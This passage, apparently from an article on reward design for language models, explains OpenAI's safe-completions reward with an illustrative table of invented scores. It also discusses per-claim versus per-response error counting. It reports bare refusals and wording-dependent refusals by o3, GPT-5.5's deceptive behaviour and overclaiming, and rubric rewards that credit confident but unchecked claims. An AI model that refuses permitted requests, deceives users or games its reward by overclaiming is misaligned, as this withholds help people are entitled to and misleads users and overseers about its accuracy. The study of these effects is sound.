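The length correction ranks the first reply above the second, and only the last rule gives the third and fourth different scores. Under the Remote Labor Index, the result would depend on how well a professional had done the same job, so the first reply could earn full credit if the professional's version was no better.

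A model's benchmark score is therefore weak evidence of how it divides its effort. An agent that finishes 80% of every task and one that completes 80% of tasks and fails the rest entirely would both score 80 on a benchmark that gives credit by sub-task. On an all-or-nothing benchmark, the first would score 0 and the second 80.

### OpenAI's change to its safety reward

Developers occasionally describe changing the shape of a reward. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain how OpenAI replaced a choice between refusing and complying when it trained GPT-5. The older method rewarded a model for correctly refusing harmful requests, which made the model's behaviour depend heavily on how a request was worded. For example, OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting fireworks remotely when the question sounded like an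 engineering problem, but refused outright when asked for the same information more bluntly.

The new method scores the reply itself:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Safety is 1 for a reply that follows the policy, 0 for a serious violation, and in between for a minor one. A reply can be helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives. The scores in this table are invented, and the last column shows what a plain average would give.

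| Reply to a risky request | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Slightly too much detail | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| General overview | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Refusal with safe alternatives | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The product gives almost no credit to either the dangerous reply or the bare refusal, whereas an average would give each about half. The product therefore works like a soft version of conjunctive aggregation, but it still gives graded credit for partial help. The drawback of this grading is that a slightly unsafe reply can earn more than a safe but less helpful one, as in the second and third rows.

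#### Measured effects

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with each method, and kept the rest of the training the same. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The new method made replies safer when the user's intent was unclear. Overall safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, though it fell slightly on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

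Among safe replies to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. On that scale, a bare refusal gets the lowest rating and a reply with useful alternatives gets a 3, so it measures much the same thing as the reward. The human reviews are a more independent check, because the reviewers judged replies to 2,000 prompts without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the new model's replies safe, compared with 87% for the old method, and found the new model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The share of replies they rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

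The released models show a similar pattern. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of those from GPT-5 in its reasoning mode. A reward that falls gradually with the severity of a violation could explain the difference, but GPT-5 also differs from o3 in its data, architecture and general ability.

Even the controlled comparison changed more than the formula. The new method changed an earlier stage of training, in which the model learns from example replies. Those examples taught it to choose between a direct answer, a safe partial answer and a refusal with alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity to allow some general information that models had refused to give. The results therefore support the changes together. A test of the formula alone would need to keep the same examples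 and policy and change only how the two scores are combined.

### Overclaiming

On prompts representative of ordinary ChatGPT use, OpenAI found that some kinds of deceptive behaviour were more common in GPT-5.5 than in GPT-5.4 Thinking and others less common. The rate of fabricated facts appeared to rise, but OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms.

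Measured improvement also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. In conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to the larger number of claims in each response. For example, if a model goes from making ten claims with a 10% error rate to thirteen with a 7.7% error rate, and the errors are independent, the share of responses with at least one error only falls from 65.1% to 64.7%. The model would earn more reward for this change if each claim were credited separately, but hardly any more if the whole response received an all-or-nothing score.

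Overclaiming could have several causes, so these observations can't show that partial credit caused it. A rubric judge may have given credit for confident statements without checking the evidence. All-or-nothing reward can have the same effect if the grader misses some false claims. Other false claims may come from the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A developer could test whether the reward matters by training copies of one model, varying only the credit for admitting uncertainty, and counting each copy's false claims on the same prompts.
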